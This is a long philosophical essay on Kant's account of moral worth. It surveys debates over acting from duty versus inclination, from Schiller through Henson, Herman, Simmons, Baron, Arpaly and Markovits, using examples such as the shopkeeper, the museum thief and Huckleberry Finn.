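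Beiser finds the reply puzzling, because Kant seems to rule out an inclination for duty and then to welcome something very like it. Winegar explains this by distinguishing joy in having acted well from attraction to duty itself. In lectures from the same period, Kant argued that duty always requires people to give up some of what they want, so nobody can simply enjoy being under it. He added that people are often reluctant to do as a duty what they would otherwise have done willingly. A virtuous person can still be pleased that she did the right thing, and doing it may satisfy some of her other desires. For Kant, her pleasure is evidence of her good disposition but does not add to the moral worth of her acts.

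According to Winegar, Kant's appeal to sublimity gives him an advantage over Schiller. If the moral law feels like tyranny to anyone who lacks an inclination for duty, it is unclear how such people could acquire that inclination, since they would hate the law and people do not easily learn to love what they hate. Kant can say that even someone who regularly fails to do her duty may feel elevated by the thought that the law comes from her own reason. But this reply depends on a claim about what people feel, and it will not reassure those who feel only guilt when they think about the moral law.

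Kant went further in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he made it a duty to cultivate sympathetic feeling (6:457). He wrote that people should seek out the poor, and should not avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons to spare themselves painful feelings. His reason was that nature gave people sympathy to accomplish what the thought of duty alone might not. This passage is hard to reconcile with the view that Kant was hostile to warm feeling.

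Kant values sympathy here mainly as a help in doing one's duty. If a woman has cultivated her sympathy and it later moves her to help when duty would not have been enough, her act still fails his test for moral worth. Beiser thinks Kant could be more generous, since Kant's complaint that inclinations are unearned doesn't apply to feelings a person has developed through her own effort. This argument is good, but it doesn't help the naturally kind person, whom most readers want to defend.

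### The hospital visitor and the rescuer

In the twentieth century, Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams applied the objection to friendship and marriage, where acting from duty looks less attractive than it does among strangers. Stocker (1976) imagines a patient who is bored and restless after a long illness. His friend Smith comes across town to see him, and when the patient thanks him warmly, Smith replies that he is only doing his duty. The patient takes this for modesty until he realises that Smith means it literally. Smith came because he thought he ought to, not because they are friends.

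Kantians can answer part of this with Korsgaard's point that a dutiful person's purpose is to help. Smith may really want to cheer the patient up, and need not be using him as an opportunity to do something dutiful. But the patient could accept this and still be disappointed. He thought Smith had come to see him in particular, when Smith would have made the same visit to another patient with an equal claim.

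Perhaps this shows only that Smith is a poor friend. Someone can deserve moral credit for a visit without giving the patient what he wanted from it. The case counts against Kant's view of moral worth only if the visit deserves less credit because duty prompted it, and the patient's disappointment doesn't establish that.

Williams (1981) discusses a man who can save only one of two people from drowning, his wife or a stranger. Suppose he is moved to save his wife by the thought that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. Williams says that he has had "one thought too many", and his wife might have hoped that the thought that she is his wife would be enough to move him.

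Isserow separates Williams's objection from the complaint about Smith. A husband might love his wife for her own sake, and not see rescuing her as a way to discharge an obligation, but still check that he was allowed to save her. Williams objects to the checking. Schiller similarly saw a fault of character in anyone who trusts his feelings so little that he has to check them against the moral law every time. Philosophers who use Williams's case against Kant make a stronger claim, that some acts have moral worth partly because the agent did not consult her conscience at all.

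### Duty as a limit on what one does from affection

Marcia Baron (1995), in *Kantian Ethics Almost Without Apology*, replies that duty can be a secondary motive. It need not prompt a person to act, but can be a standing commitment that limits what she is willing to do from other motives. Someone with this commitment can act from love or sympathy, but not without regard to what is right.

In Isserow's example, Beth wants to help her friend John move house because he needs her and she is fond of him. If there were a disaster nearby and rescuers needed her medical skills, she would judge that helping John was wrong and would not help him. There is no disaster, so she spends the day carrying boxes out of affection. If John asked why she came, she would truthfully say that he needed a hand. Smith made his visit out of duty, whereas duty only determines when Beth would stay away.

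Baron uses this idea to assess how people conduct their lives as a whole, whereas Philip Stratton-Lake (2000) uses it to test particular acts. On his view, an act has moral worth if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right, and has a secondary motive that disposes her to act on those reasons only if she judges the act to be right.

Isserow doubts that the filter solves Williams's problem. Beth goes to John only because she judges that she may, so her help still depends on her conscience. But Isserow thinks this is much less damaging than Williams's admirers suppose. Affection can blind people to other people's claims, and it would be worse if Beth were prepared to help John however much it harmed everyone else. Susan Wolf has argued that a person compromises a relationship if she cares for those she loves only on condition that morality permits it. Isserow replies that even if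 this is true, it is hard to see why some concern for morality should deprive an act of all moral worth.

Isserow's main objection is that moral worth should not require the filter. Suppose a parent makes a great sacrifice for her child, and would have made it even if it had meant breaking a promise to someone in greater need. In fact there is no such promise, and the sacrifice is right. The parent is responding to her child's needs, which matter morally. Isserow finds it too strict to deny the sacrifice moral worth because the parent did not make it conditional on being permissible. She adds that young children and people with cognitive impairments may not grasp moral concepts well enough to have such a filter, yet people praise them for their kindness and often mean it.

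A Kantian may answer that this parent was lucky her devotion did not lead her to do wrong. That is true, but it would be odd to conclude that she deserves no more credit than a politician who visits sick children to improve his poll ratings.

Isserow finds another way to understand a secondary motive in Paul Benson (1987), and compares the motive to a sleeping bodyguard. Beth's concern for morality stays in the background until something suggests that she might be about to do wrong, so she does not have to judge that helping John is permissible before she sets off. Philip Pettit makes a similar point about friends. A good person helps a friend move apartments without a second thought, but stops to think if the friend wants help moving a body.

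Beth then has no extra thought, and Williams's objection disappears. However, Isserow thinks this pushes duty too far into the background for a plausible account of moral worth. If the bodyguard sleeps all day, it is hard to see how he could be the reason Beth deserves credit for carrying the boxes. He shows that she would have behaved well in other circumstances, but that seems to be a fact about her character. Isserow is also dissatisfied with accounts that move the whole question to character, because they don't do several of the things people want an account of moral worth to do.

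Baron's idea therefore works better as a description of a good person than as a condition for an act's moral worth. It shows how someone can be thoroughly committed to duty and still visit her friends because she likes them, but not that acts done from affection without this commitment lack moral worth. Isserow suggests that a workable alternative may be to treat acting from duty as enough for moral worth but not necessary for it.

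### Whether the best acts are spontaneous

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*, Arridge (2025) comes closer to the view that people often attribute to Schiller. He starts from the reports of morally exemplary people, who say that they responded to complex and demanding situations spontaneously, without deliberating. Arridge thinks that philosophers should try to vindicate such testimony where they can, because the moral judgements of virtuous people are more reliable than those of philosophers or of people in general.

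He argues that an act is fully morally worthy only if it is both spontaneous and responsive to reasons. An act that follows deliberation can have a kind of moral worth that spontaneous acts lack, but it also has a defect that keeps it from being fully worthy. So the husband who stops to ask whether he may save his wife might deserve some, but not full, credit.

This supports Schiller's preference for the beautiful soul over the pupil who can justify every step. Arridge goes further than Schiller by counting spontaneity towards the moral worth of particular acts, whereas Schiller credited only the beautiful soul's character. But Arridge's view doesn't directly support Schiller's claim that people ought to enjoy doing their duty, because a woman who runs into a burning house without stopping to think may be terrified and hate doing it.

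Arridge's conclusion also does not refute Kant unless acting from duty requires deliberation. Kant's grieving philanthropist has to tear himself out of his insensibility, but someone with a long habit of honesty can return a lost wallet because it isn't hers, without considering whether to keep it. Her motive may still be duty even though she acts spontaneously.

The testimony is also weaker evidence about motives than about deliberation. A rescuer can probably remember whether she stopped to think, but she is less able to tell whether sympathy, duty or some idea of herself moved her, for the same reasons that Kant doubted anyone could be certain of their own motives. Reckless people also act without deliberating, so most of the credit in Arridge's account must come from the reasons the rescuer responded to.

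## Acts done from duty and inclination together: Henson and Herman

Kant does not say what credit his philanthropist would deserve if he helped a neighbour both because he wanted to and because he thought he ought to. Most people who help their neighbours probably have both motives. If wanting to help removes the moral worth of helping, very few acts of help have any, and people who help grudgingly deserve credit that people who help cheerfully do not.

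An act is overdetermined when the agent has two motives for it, each strong enough to produce it alone. Richard Henson discussed such acts in "What Kant Might Have Said" (1979), and Barbara Herman replied in "On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty" (1981). Both wanted to show that Kant need not conclude that a person who helps cheerfully deserves no credit, but they disagreed about what role the motive of duty must play for an act to have moral worth.

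### Henson's two models

Henson thought that Kant could have meant two different things by moral worth, and he named them after military records. A soldier receives a battle citation as praise for winning a hard fight, while a fitness report is an assessment of the soldier's condition, which may be excellent even if there has been no fighting. Banham (2011), in *Richard Henson and Kant on Moral Worth*, explains that moral worth in the first sense means that the agent won a significant battle against evil, and in the second that she was in a fit moral condition when she acted.

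On the battle-citation model, an act that duty requires has moral worth only if respect for duty was the sole motive in its favour. On the fitness-report model, it has moral worth if respect for duty was present and would have been enough by itself, whatever other motives the agent had.

Suppose a shopkeeper gives a child the right change. He thinks he ought to, and he also expects honesty to keep his customers coming back. There are four possibilities, depending on which of his motives would have been enough on its own.

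| Duty alone would have been enough | Profit alone would have been enough | Battle citation | Fitness report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | No moral worth | Moral worth |
| Yes | No | No moral worth | Moral worth |
| No | Yes | No moral worth | No moral worth |
| No | No (he is honest only because the two motives combine) | No moral worth | No moral worth |

The shopkeeper never earns the battle citation, because in every row he has some interest in profit that favours honesty. Even his slight wish to keep the child's custom, in the second row, is enough to disqualify him. To earn the citation, he would have to be honest when honesty brought him nothing, or when he was tempted to cheat.

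The third row fits one reading of Kant's shopkeeper. *How Reason Causes Action* describes him as a grocer who may believe that fair prices are worth charging even if they don't keep his customers, but who would then lack sufficient incentive to charge them. Marcia Baron calls a case like this, where the act is due mostly to desires or circumstances, a "hybrid motive".

The last row is harder to accept. Without a conscience, the man would have cheated the child, so his sense of duty affected what he did. Yet he gets no more credit on the fitness report than a man who cares only about money. Many people would give him some credit, but neither model allows for partial credit.

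Henson thought the *Groundwork* contains the battle citation model, mainly because Kant credits the philanthropist only once he helps "without any inclination". He found the fitness report model in the *Doctrine of Virtue*, the second part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where Kant describes duties to adopt an end, such as other people's happiness. Henson held that a person can fulfil these duties only by acting from duty. But a person who has adopted the end may also enjoy pursuing it.

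This gave Henson a reply to Schiller's charge that Kant devalues kindness. As Banham explains, the charge depends on both the claim that inclination deprives an act of moral worth and the claim that it is a moral defect not to perform acts that have moral worth. Henson found only the first claim in the *Groundwork* and only the second in the *Doctrine of Virtue*. A soldier can deserve a medal for bravery under fire without anyone having a reason to wish for the battle. In the same way, Henson thought people have no duty to get into situations where only duty could move them, and shouldn't wish to be in them.

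The reply makes Kant's two books inconsistent. Henson accepted this and blamed Kant for not thinking enough about overdetermined acts. The reply also answers only part of the complaint. It shows that Kant need not tell people to become cold, but on the battle-citation model the cheerful helper still gets less credit than the grudging one.

### Herman's objection to the fitness report

Henson's fitness-report model seems to give the right answer about the cheerful helper. Herman objected that saying duty "would have been enough" can mean two things, and that the model fails on either reading.

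Saying that duty was sufficient might mean only that it would have produced the act if the other motive had been missing. This condition is too weak. Suppose the shopkeeper's sense of duty pulls him towards honesty with a strength of 3, his interest in profit pulls the same way with a strength of 5, and his reluctance to count out the coins, from laziness, pulls against them with a strength of 1. Either motive alone would overcome his laziness, so the act is overdetermined and meets Henson's fitness-report standard. Now suppose that a rival closes down and cheating becomes profitable. Profit and laziness together pull against honesty with a strength of 6, and his sense of duty is still 3, so he cheats. He was honest before because duty and profit happened to agree. Isserow notes that the same problem arises for someone who acts from duty and sympathy, because sympathy may favour the wrong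 act on another occasion.

The obvious repair is to require a sense of duty strong enough to prevail whether inclinations support or oppose it. Herman called this the "greater-strength" interpretation and rejected it too. Banham, in *Barbara Herman and Kant on Moral Worth* (2011), explains that it makes the two models nearly the same, since duty must be strong enough to overcome opposing inclinations even when there are none. It also turns moral worth into virtue, because only people who would resist every temptation could earn credit for an honest act. A woman who returned a wallet would get no credit if a bribe would have persuaded her to keep it, even though nobody offered her one.

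Nicol (2000), in *The Fate of Overdetermined Actions in Barbara Herman's Analysis*, draws two conditions from this argument. The right act must be the non-accidental effect of the agent's concern for duty, and it must keep its moral worth even if the agent would have failed in other circumstances. These conditions are in tension. Herman faults the shopkeeper's honesty because he would have cheated in a different market, but she also says that a person's likely failures elsewhere don't discredit what that person does now. Herman can satisfy both conditions only if non-accidentality depends on something about the act itself rather than on how the agent would have behaved in other circumstances. She thinks it depends on the motive the agent acted on.

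### An interest in the rightness of the act

On Herman's account, a moral motive is one that gives the agent an interest in the rightness of her act. If she acts from it, the act's rightness is "the nonaccidental effect of the agent's concern" (quoted in Kahn, *Non-accidental rightness and the guise of the objectively good*).

Her best-known example shows what happens without this interest. A sympathetic man sees someone late at night struggling to carry a heavy load out of the back door of an art museum. He feels for the person and goes to help, but the person is a thief.

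The man's sympathy for the thief is the same feeling that would lead him to help a neighbour with a sofa. He wants to relieve somebody's struggle, and this motive doesn't depend on whether helping would be right. Herman doesn't claim that sympathetic people often help thieves. She allows that a non-moral motive might lead to right acts with any degree of regularity, but she would still call the result "a fortuitous alignment of motives and circumstances".

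One objection is that the example is unfair to sympathy, because a man with wider sympathies would also feel for the museum's visitors and might put the load down. But wider sympathies would only make his mistake less likely, and Herman can imagine a case where they mislead him too. A more serious objection is that an interest in rightness can also mislead. A man who mistakenly believed that the museum had stolen the paintings might help the thief because he thought it was his duty. Arpaly thinks that responding to what makes an act right is enough for moral worth, and she denies that the museum case shows that the agent must care about rightness.

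Herman then reinterprets the grieving philanthropist. Henson took the case to show that an act has moral worth only if duty is its sole motive. Herman takes it to be about a particular man who had always relied on his sympathy, so losing it gave him his first occasion to act from duty. Her reading implies that this man's earlier acts had no moral worth, but not that a man who had acted from duty all along would lose credit for being fond of the people he helped.

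Herman uses Kant's distinction between an incentive and a motive to explain how such a man could be fond of people and still act from duty alone. An incentive is anything that could move a person to act, such as sympathy, the prospect of profit or respect for the moral law. It becomes a motive when she takes it as her reason and makes it part of her maxim. The shopkeeper may know that honesty is profitable, and be pleased about it, without being honest for that reason. Herman holds that his act has moral worth if its rightness was his only reason. An act can therefore be overdetermined by incentives and still have moral worth, but not if two motives produced it.

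Herman's view differs from Henson's fitness report even when either of the shopkeeper's motives would have been enough on its own. Henson gives him credit because duty could have produced the honest act, but Herman gives him none if he was in fact thinking of his profits, because duty then didn't produce it.

On Herman's account, a person's temptations and the strength of her sense of duty may still depend on luck. In a passage that Simmons quotes, Herman accepts this but says that chance affects only who is able to act in a morally worthy way. On this view, a woman with a happy upbringing may be lucky to care about what is right, but when she acts on that concern, it is no accident that she does the right thing.

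### Duty as a motive and duty as a limit

Duty can prompt an act, as when someone returns a lost wallet because she ought to. It can also be what Herman calls a limiting condition, the role Baron gives it as a secondary motive.

Thrift has a similar limiting role. A thrifty man who wants a car will reject a model that costs more than it is worth to him. His thrift limits which car he buys, but it wouldn't make him buy a car if he didn't want one. Duty is unusual because it can both stop a woman from doing something she wants to do and move her to do something she doesn't want to do at all.

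Whether the motive of duty prompts an act or only limits it depends partly on the act. Nobody has a duty to eat lunch in one café instead of another, so nobody can choose a café from duty. But a person committed to morality would go elsewhere if she learned that her favourite café cheated its waiters. Until then, she goes there because she likes the soup, and duty only limits her choice. When duty requires an act, as it requires a shopkeeper to give the right change, a person can do it because it is required. Herman reserves moral worth for acts done for that reason.

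Duty's limiting role therefore helps the cheerful helper less than it first seems to. Isserow's Beth helps her friend move house out of affection but would not do so if it were wrong, so duty limits what she does. Her help still lacks moral worth on Herman's account, because she acts on affection. Isserow quotes Weber's complaint that Herman makes it safe to have emotions but "fails to make it safe to act on one's emotions". This complaint seems right, because Herman shows that a dutiful person can be glad to help, but people who object to Kant usually have in mind someone who helps *because* she is fond of her friend.

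### Whether one can have two motives and act on one

Noa Latham doubts that Herman's description of the dutiful but fond helper makes sense. Latham argues that someone who has several motives for an act can't be moved by only one of them, and concludes that we have to take the *Groundwork* at face value, so that an act has moral worth only when duty is the only motive the agent has. Lewis White Beck had raised the same puzzle in 1955. He saw "an open contradiction" in saying that a man did something purely from one motive when he had two and each would lead him to do it.

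Herman's defenders can reply that the puzzle depends on what a motive is. Isserow explains that on the usual empiricist view, desires are causes, so a desire that contributes nothing to an act does not seem to be a motive for it. On Herman's Kantian view, a desire is at first only an incentive, and the agent decides whether to make it her reason.

Even on the causal view, a desire could be idle without outright contradiction, just as a hospital's emergency generator may be able to power the lights but not be powering them because the mains supply is working. But a switched-off generator is a poor model of a man who likes his neighbour and enjoys helping him. If his affection makes him walk faster and smile at the door, it is hard to believe that it plays no part in his going.

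Ferguson (2012), in *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*, thinks the dispute depends on Kant's theory of freedom. He asks whether that theory is consistent with what he calls the "always causal" framework, which Latham's argument assumes. He argues that if we accept the framework, Herman's position fails, and so does her criticism of Henson. But he denies that we must then accept Latham's conclusion. He offers a criterion for deciding when duty determines an act by an agent who also has non-moral motives. Isserow describes the result as a compromise, on which duty must be one of the agent's motives but need not be the only one.

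Ferguson's answer is more promising for the cheerful helper than Herman's, because it lets affection contribute to the act. It also brings back Henson's original question of how much duty must contribute. The shopkeeper whose conscience and greed are each too weak to produce the act alone has duty among his motives, so Ferguson's criterion must distinguish him from someone for whom duty determined the act.

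Nicol objects to Herman for a different reason. She grants the distinction between incentives and motives, but points out that it only helps with what she calls weakly overdetermined acts, where the agent has other inclinations but doesn't act on them. In a strongly overdetermined act, the agent acts for both moral and non-moral reasons. A kind shopkeeper, for example, might be fair to his customers both because it is right and because he cares about them. Herman says that a non-moral motive in the maxim is "disqualifying", so the kind shopkeeper gets no credit, while a greedy one who forces himself to be fair does. Nicol concludes that Herman's defence leaves Kant's view as counterintuitive as before.

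### Simmons on acts and persons

Simmons argues that both Henson and Herman misunderstand what gives an act moral worth. They treat duty as a "tug" or "pull" that can be stronger or weaker than others, like the 3 and the 5 in the shopkeeper's case. Simmons thinks that for Kant, an agent adopts a principle, and adopting a principle isn't a matter of degree.

He therefore asks what the shopkeeper's maxim is. It could be "I shall always be honest in my dealings with others" or "I shall always act honestly, except when the profit motive says not to". A man with either maxim might give the right change today even if he had no interest in profit, so both could pass Henson's fitness report. But only the maxim without the exception gives the shopkeeper's act moral worth. If he holds that maxim, profit doesn't bring about his honest act, and it wouldn't sway him if it favoured cheating.

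Simmons also relies on Kant's *Religion* to deny that duty and self-love could rank equally in a maxim. Kant argues that a person who fully accepted both principles would be good and evil at once, which he thinks is impossible. In his view, everyone is moved by both principles, and a good person differs from an evil one in which principle she makes the condition of the other. This suggests a Kantian could reply to Nicol that the kind shopkeeper who gives two reasons must have ranked them, and that his credit depends on whether he would still be fair to a customer he disliked.

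Simmons's distinction between the worth of acts and the worth of persons applies to more than the loving mother. The two also differ when a well-meaning person is powerless to help, when no duty applies, and when a person knows what she ought to do but is too weak to do it. Simmons argues against Schiller that the man who gladly serves his friends may sometimes act from pleasure and sometimes from duty, but his own moral worth stays the same as long as he has adopted the right principle.

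Herman objected to Simmons in correspondence that a person might be fully committed to duty today only because she has nothing better to do, or because she fears eternal punishment, and lose her commitment tomorrow. Simmons answers that the commitment counts only if it comes from respect for the moral law, which rules out boredom and fear. He accepts that even a genuine commitment may not last, but a woman who later becomes corrupt could still have been morally worthy when she was honest.

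That answer is reasonable, but Simmons has trouble accounting for weakness of will. He says the shopkeeper holds the honest maxim only if he would have been honest whatever the external circumstances, leaving aside extremes such as torture. He also says a person can adopt the moral law and fail to live up to it out of weakness. If a large enough temptation would have made the shopkeeper cheat, it is unclear whether he held the honest maxim weakly or held a maxim with an exception. Simmons can't easily choose the first description, because he says Kant's maxims don't admit half-hearted commitment. But that description is the more natural one for most people who try to be honest.

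### Kahn on Herman, Korsgaard and evil

Herman claims that acting from duty makes an act non-accidentally right. If so, the motive of duty must be infallible, meaning that nobody can act from duty and do wrong. Kahn thinks Kantians have overlooked this consequence, and argues that it is incompatible with Korsgaard's equally influential claim that rational agents always take the ends they pursue to be objectively good.

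A person might do wrong because she tries to do right and fails, or because she doesn't try. Kahn thinks Herman rules out the first explanation by holding that the motive of duty always succeeds. Korsgaard rules out the second, since she thinks everyone at least takes herself to be acting as reason permits. Together, the two claims make evil impossible, but each philosopher can explain evil if the other's claim is set aside. Kahn notes that Herman generally attributes it to a failure of will, while Korsgaard attributes it to a failure to represent one's end correctly, usually through self-deception.

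One might object that Korsgaard can't mean anything so strong, because people pursue many ends that have no moral importance, such as reading a book. Kahn replies that taking an end to be objectively good only means taking it to be permissible. But his argument needs a further step, because a man who persuades himself that it is all right to cheat his brother takes his end to be permissible without necessarily acting from duty, even as a limit. Self-love may have produced his belief. Kahn tries to supply this step by reading Korsgaard as attributing to every agent an underlying maxim of always acting in accordance with reason. A defender of Herman could answer that having this maxim isn't the same as acting on it.

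Kahn would give up both claims, and he thinks Kant rejected both. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:401), Kant says that people can be wrong about whether something is a duty. He also says that to lack conscience is to tend to ignore its judgement, which implies that people can pursue ends they don't take to be good. The main evidence for Herman's claim is Kant's remark that acts already recognised as contrary to duty cannot be done from duty (4:397). Kahn reads this as a claim about an agent who recognises that her own act is wrong, so it doesn't rule out that a sincerely mistaken person could do a wrong act from duty.

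Herman could avoid the problem by making the weaker claim that an act done from duty can be non-accidentally right even if an interest in rightness sometimes leads people to act wrongly. In the same way, a doctor's correct diagnosis needn't be an accident just because she sometimes gets one wrong. But on this weaker claim, the museum case no longer counts against sympathy merely because sympathy led a man to help a thief.

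## Arpaly and Markovits: worth comes from acting on the reasons that make the act right

Herman thought that an act has moral worth only if the agent cares about its rightness. Arpaly and Markovits think it is enough to care about whatever makes the act right. If helping a neighbour is right because he is in pain, then a woman who helps him because he is in pain deserves credit, even if she has never asked herself what her duty is.

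For Arpaly, to be praiseworthy for doing the right thing is to have done it "for the relevant moral reasons, that is, the reasons making it right". She reaches this view by asking what is wrong with Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices for the sake of profit and whose honesty seems accidental. She thinks the problem is that his reason for charging a fair price has nothing to do with why fair prices are right. The unreliability of the profit motive is not the whole problem, since he would deserve no more credit in a world where that motive always led people to do right.

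Arpaly thinks that Kant and Aristotle both relied on this idea, and that it is easy to confuse with another. "Acting for moral reasons" can mean acting on considerations that are in fact moral reasons, or on considerations that one believes to be moral reasons. These usually coincide for someone with sensible moral beliefs, but they can differ when a person's moral beliefs are badly wrong, as in Arpaly's two main examples.

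### Ron, who refrains from murder for a bad reason

After the assassination of the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin, some Jewish extremists said that the murder was horrible mostly because a Jew had killed a Jew. Arpaly imagines an extremist called Ron, who thinks killing is wrong only when the victim is Jewish. He longs to kill a Jewish woman called Tamara, but he leaves her alone because he also wants to do what is right.

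Ron does the right thing because he correctly believes it is right. But Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why it is wrong to kill her. Arpaly concludes that it is only an accident that Ron acts rightly, and that he deserves no praise. If she is right, a concern for rightness is not sufficient for moral worth.

Arpaly denies that devotion to a mistaken morality earns any credit in itself, so in her view Ron deserves none merely for obeying his conscience when he badly wanted to do otherwise. She suggests that when we feel some respect for people who serve a bad cause, we may be responding to a decent motive mixed in with the bad ones. Her example is Hans Miklas, a character in Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto*, who joins the Nazi party early on, partly out of hatred and partly because he is disgusted by corruption and wants social justice. When the party takes power and corruption gets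 worse, he publicly denounces the regime, knowing that this will destroy him. Arpaly thinks Miklas cared about justice all along, but Ron, as she describes him, has no such motive.

A defender of the rightness view can also answer that Ron lacks moral knowledge, because he holds his true belief about Tamara for a terrible reason. Perhaps an act has moral worth when the agent wants to do what is right and *knows* what is right, which is roughly the view Sliwa later defended. Arpaly grants that this combination might be sufficient. She denies that it is necessary, and to show this she needs an example of someone who does right while believing that he is doing wrong.

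### Huckleberry Finn, who thinks he is doing wrong

Akrasia is acting against one's best judgement. It usually suggests weakness, as when someone decides to stop drinking and has another glass. But a person's best judgement can be mistaken, and then acting against it may be right. Arpaly calls this "inverse akrasia". Some cases of it are plainly flukes, but she thinks her best-known example need not be one.

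In Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, a white boy from Missouri travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has learned his society's morality and believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson. As they get closer to where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience torments him. He is horrified when Jim says he will steal his own children out of slavery if he can't buy them. Huck sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. But when two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he can't make himself tell the truth. He says the man is white, and blames himself for being too weak to do right.

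Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, treats this as a conflict between a bad morality and sympathy, which sympathy wins. By sympathy he means any kind of fellow-feeling, and he insists that a feeling is not a judgement about what one ought to do. A mother may feel for a sick child who screams at the sight of the doctor, but she should still hand the child over. Bennett's main evidence is that Huck's reasons all support his conscience. Huck tells himself that Miss Watson never did him any harm, and that Jim's children belong to a man he doesn't even know. He gives no comparable reasons on the other side. When Jim calls him his only friend, Huck says only that it "kind of take the tuck all out of me", and when Jim praises him for keeping his promise, he feels sick.

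If that is the whole story, Arpaly agrees that Huck earns no praise, because he is a racist boy who accidentally does something good. She compares this to his being moved to help by some primitive mechanism, like the one that makes people favour animals with big eyes. But she offers another reading, in which Huck constantly notices things about Jim during their weeks together without deliberating about them. Jim talks like him and has the same knowledge, ignorance and superstitions. Huck comes to see Jim as a person like himself, without ever forming the thought that Jim is his equal. He even finds himself apologising to Jim, which would have been unthinkable for someone who really regarded a black man as less than human. Arpaly compares him to people with liberal opinions who cross the road when they see someone of another race, except that Huck's opinions are racist and his reactions are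 not.

On this reading, Huck is reluctant to betray Jim largely because Jim is a person, and that is one of the things that make it wrong to betray him. Arpaly's claim is that Huck doesn't believe anywhere in his mind that he is doing right, not just that he has no time to think about morality when the men question him. He acts for a moral reason without knowing that it is one, and she concludes that he is "a good boy with imperfect knowledge".

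Bennett is right about what Huck can put into words, but people often act for reasons they couldn't state, so this doesn't settle what moved him. It also seems relevant that Huck falters when Jim mentions friendship and a promise, since a merely squeamish boy would be more likely to falter at the thought of Jim in chains. But Huck might also have weakened because Jim had thanked him for a kindness he was about to betray, and this would involve less recognition of Jim as a person than Arpaly's reading needs.

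Clarke (2020) argues in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that a careful reading of the whole novel supports neither Bennett's lesson nor Arpaly's, and that this is clearest in the final chapters. There Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's absurdly elaborate escape plan, which keeps Jim locked up for weeks longer than necessary. That is hard to reconcile with a deep appreciation of Jim's personhood. But it matters less to Arpaly's argument than to Twain's readers, because she claims only that Huck is praiseworthy on some reconstructions of his motives. To refute the rightness view, she needs just the possibility of a boy who is moved by Jim's personhood and thinks himself wicked for it. Sliwa replies that even this boy's act lacks moral worth.

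Huck's case is less unusual than it seems. Arpaly describes a student who waves a copy of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, but loses sleep helping his classmates. On the view that only people who follow their conscious principles act for moral reasons, he is a bad person who happens to behave well. Most of us would say that he is a good person who is bad at philosophy. A Kantian also can't explain the credit he deserves by saying that he has trained his inclinations well, because neither he nor Huck has done so.

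Arpaly still thinks moral beliefs matter. Huck would be a better person if his were not appalling. Someone who can't tell his virtues from his vices is likely to make himself worse when he tries to improve. She adds that some right acts, such as voting for the right candidate, are very hard to perform without good moral thinking.

### How depth of concern affects praise

Two people can act for the right reasons yet deserve different amounts of praise. Arpaly therefore adds a second clause to her formula: an agent is more praiseworthy, other things being equal, the stronger the moral concern behind the act. By moral concern she means concern for what is in fact morally relevant, whatever the agent believes morality to be. Without this qualification, Ron's scruples would count in his favour.

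Arpaly takes concern to be a kind of desire, but offers no full theory of it. She distinguishes it from reflective endorsement, since a woman can care deeply about a man while believing that she shouldn't, or without realising that she does. She also distinguishes it from intensity of feeling, since a thirsty person may feel her desire for a soda more keenly than her concern for her friends. Arpaly describes three signs of deep moral concern. People who have it tend to feel guilt at the thought of doing wrong, they notice things that others miss, such as a joke that is about to hurt someone, and it takes more to stop them from acting morally. She relies mostly on the last sign, and thinks that all three are fallible.

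She illustrates it with three benefactors. One would go on helping people even if severe depression made it hard for her to pay attention to them. Another helps only as long as she has no serious troubles of her own. The third gets a call from a charity on a Sunday morning, thinks "Oh, why not?" and gives because her credit card is within reach of the bed. Arpaly says that all three act for moral reasons, just as someone who asks on a whim for milk instead of cream with her chocolate cake does so for the sake of her health. But the third deserves very little praise, because she wouldn't have given if her credit card had been slightly farther away.

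This also allows Arpaly to distinguish Huck from a much worse inverse akratic. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, complained in his diaries of attacks of "weakness of will", by which he meant compassion for the regime's victims. Arpaly supposes that one evening, when he is too tired to resist, he lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany for the same reasons that move Huck. He still deserves hardly any praise, because he normally overcame his compassion with ease and gave in to it only when exhausted. Huck's concern for Jim is strong enough to overcome his convictions even when he is fully alert.

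A harder case is someone whose strong feelings make no difference to what he does. Bennett argues that Heinrich Himmler, who ran the concentration camps, kept his human sympathies but thought it his duty to override them, and suffered nausea and stomach convulsions as a result. Driver, in a review of Arpaly's 2003 book *Unprincipled Virtue*, says that such people respond emotionally to the right sorts of reasons. She thinks they differ from Huck, in the end, in what they do, or could reasonably be expected to do, for other people. Arpaly can reach the same verdict without judging by consequences. Himmler did no right act that her formula could credit, and if the depth of a concern depends mainly on what it takes to stop someone from acting on it, his concern was shallow even though it made him ill.

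The same measure applies to blame. If being charitable while grieving takes deep concern, then failing to be charitable in that state shows little indifference. A cheerful person who refuses to help is more blameworthy, because helping would have taken little concern. Arpaly adds that, other things being equal, people who wrong others out of ill will deserve more blame than people who do it out of indifference.

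### Markovits's Coincident Reasons Thesis

Markovits calls her version of the view the Coincident Reasons Thesis. As quoted in Toppinen's *From duty for the right reasons* (2018), it holds that an action is morally worthy if and only if the agent's "motivating reasons for acting coincide with the reasons morally justifying the action". She must do what she morally ought to do, for the reasons why she ought to do it. Markovits adds that these will be "the reasons for which the moral law requires it" and will not include the reason "that the moral law requires it".

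Her argument depends on the difference between a verdict and the reasons for it. Suppose a doctor ought to tell a patient about a risk because the patient has to decide about his own treatment. "I ought to tell him" sums up the reasons for telling him but isn't a further reason. A doctor who tells him because the decision is his has responded to everything that counts in favour of telling him. It is hard to see what she would be missing if she never concluded that she was obliged to.

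Markovits thinks Kantians should accept this too, although her thesis contradicts the view usually ascribed to Kant. Her thesis doesn't specify what makes acts right, so a Kantian can use Kant's own answer. In one of his formulations of the moral law, Kant says people must treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. If that is why we ought to help someone, the worthy helper is moved by the fact that the other person matters in her own right. On Arpaly's reading, Huck helps Jim for very nearly this reason. So does Korsgaard's dutiful woman, who thinks other people's needs make a claim on her.

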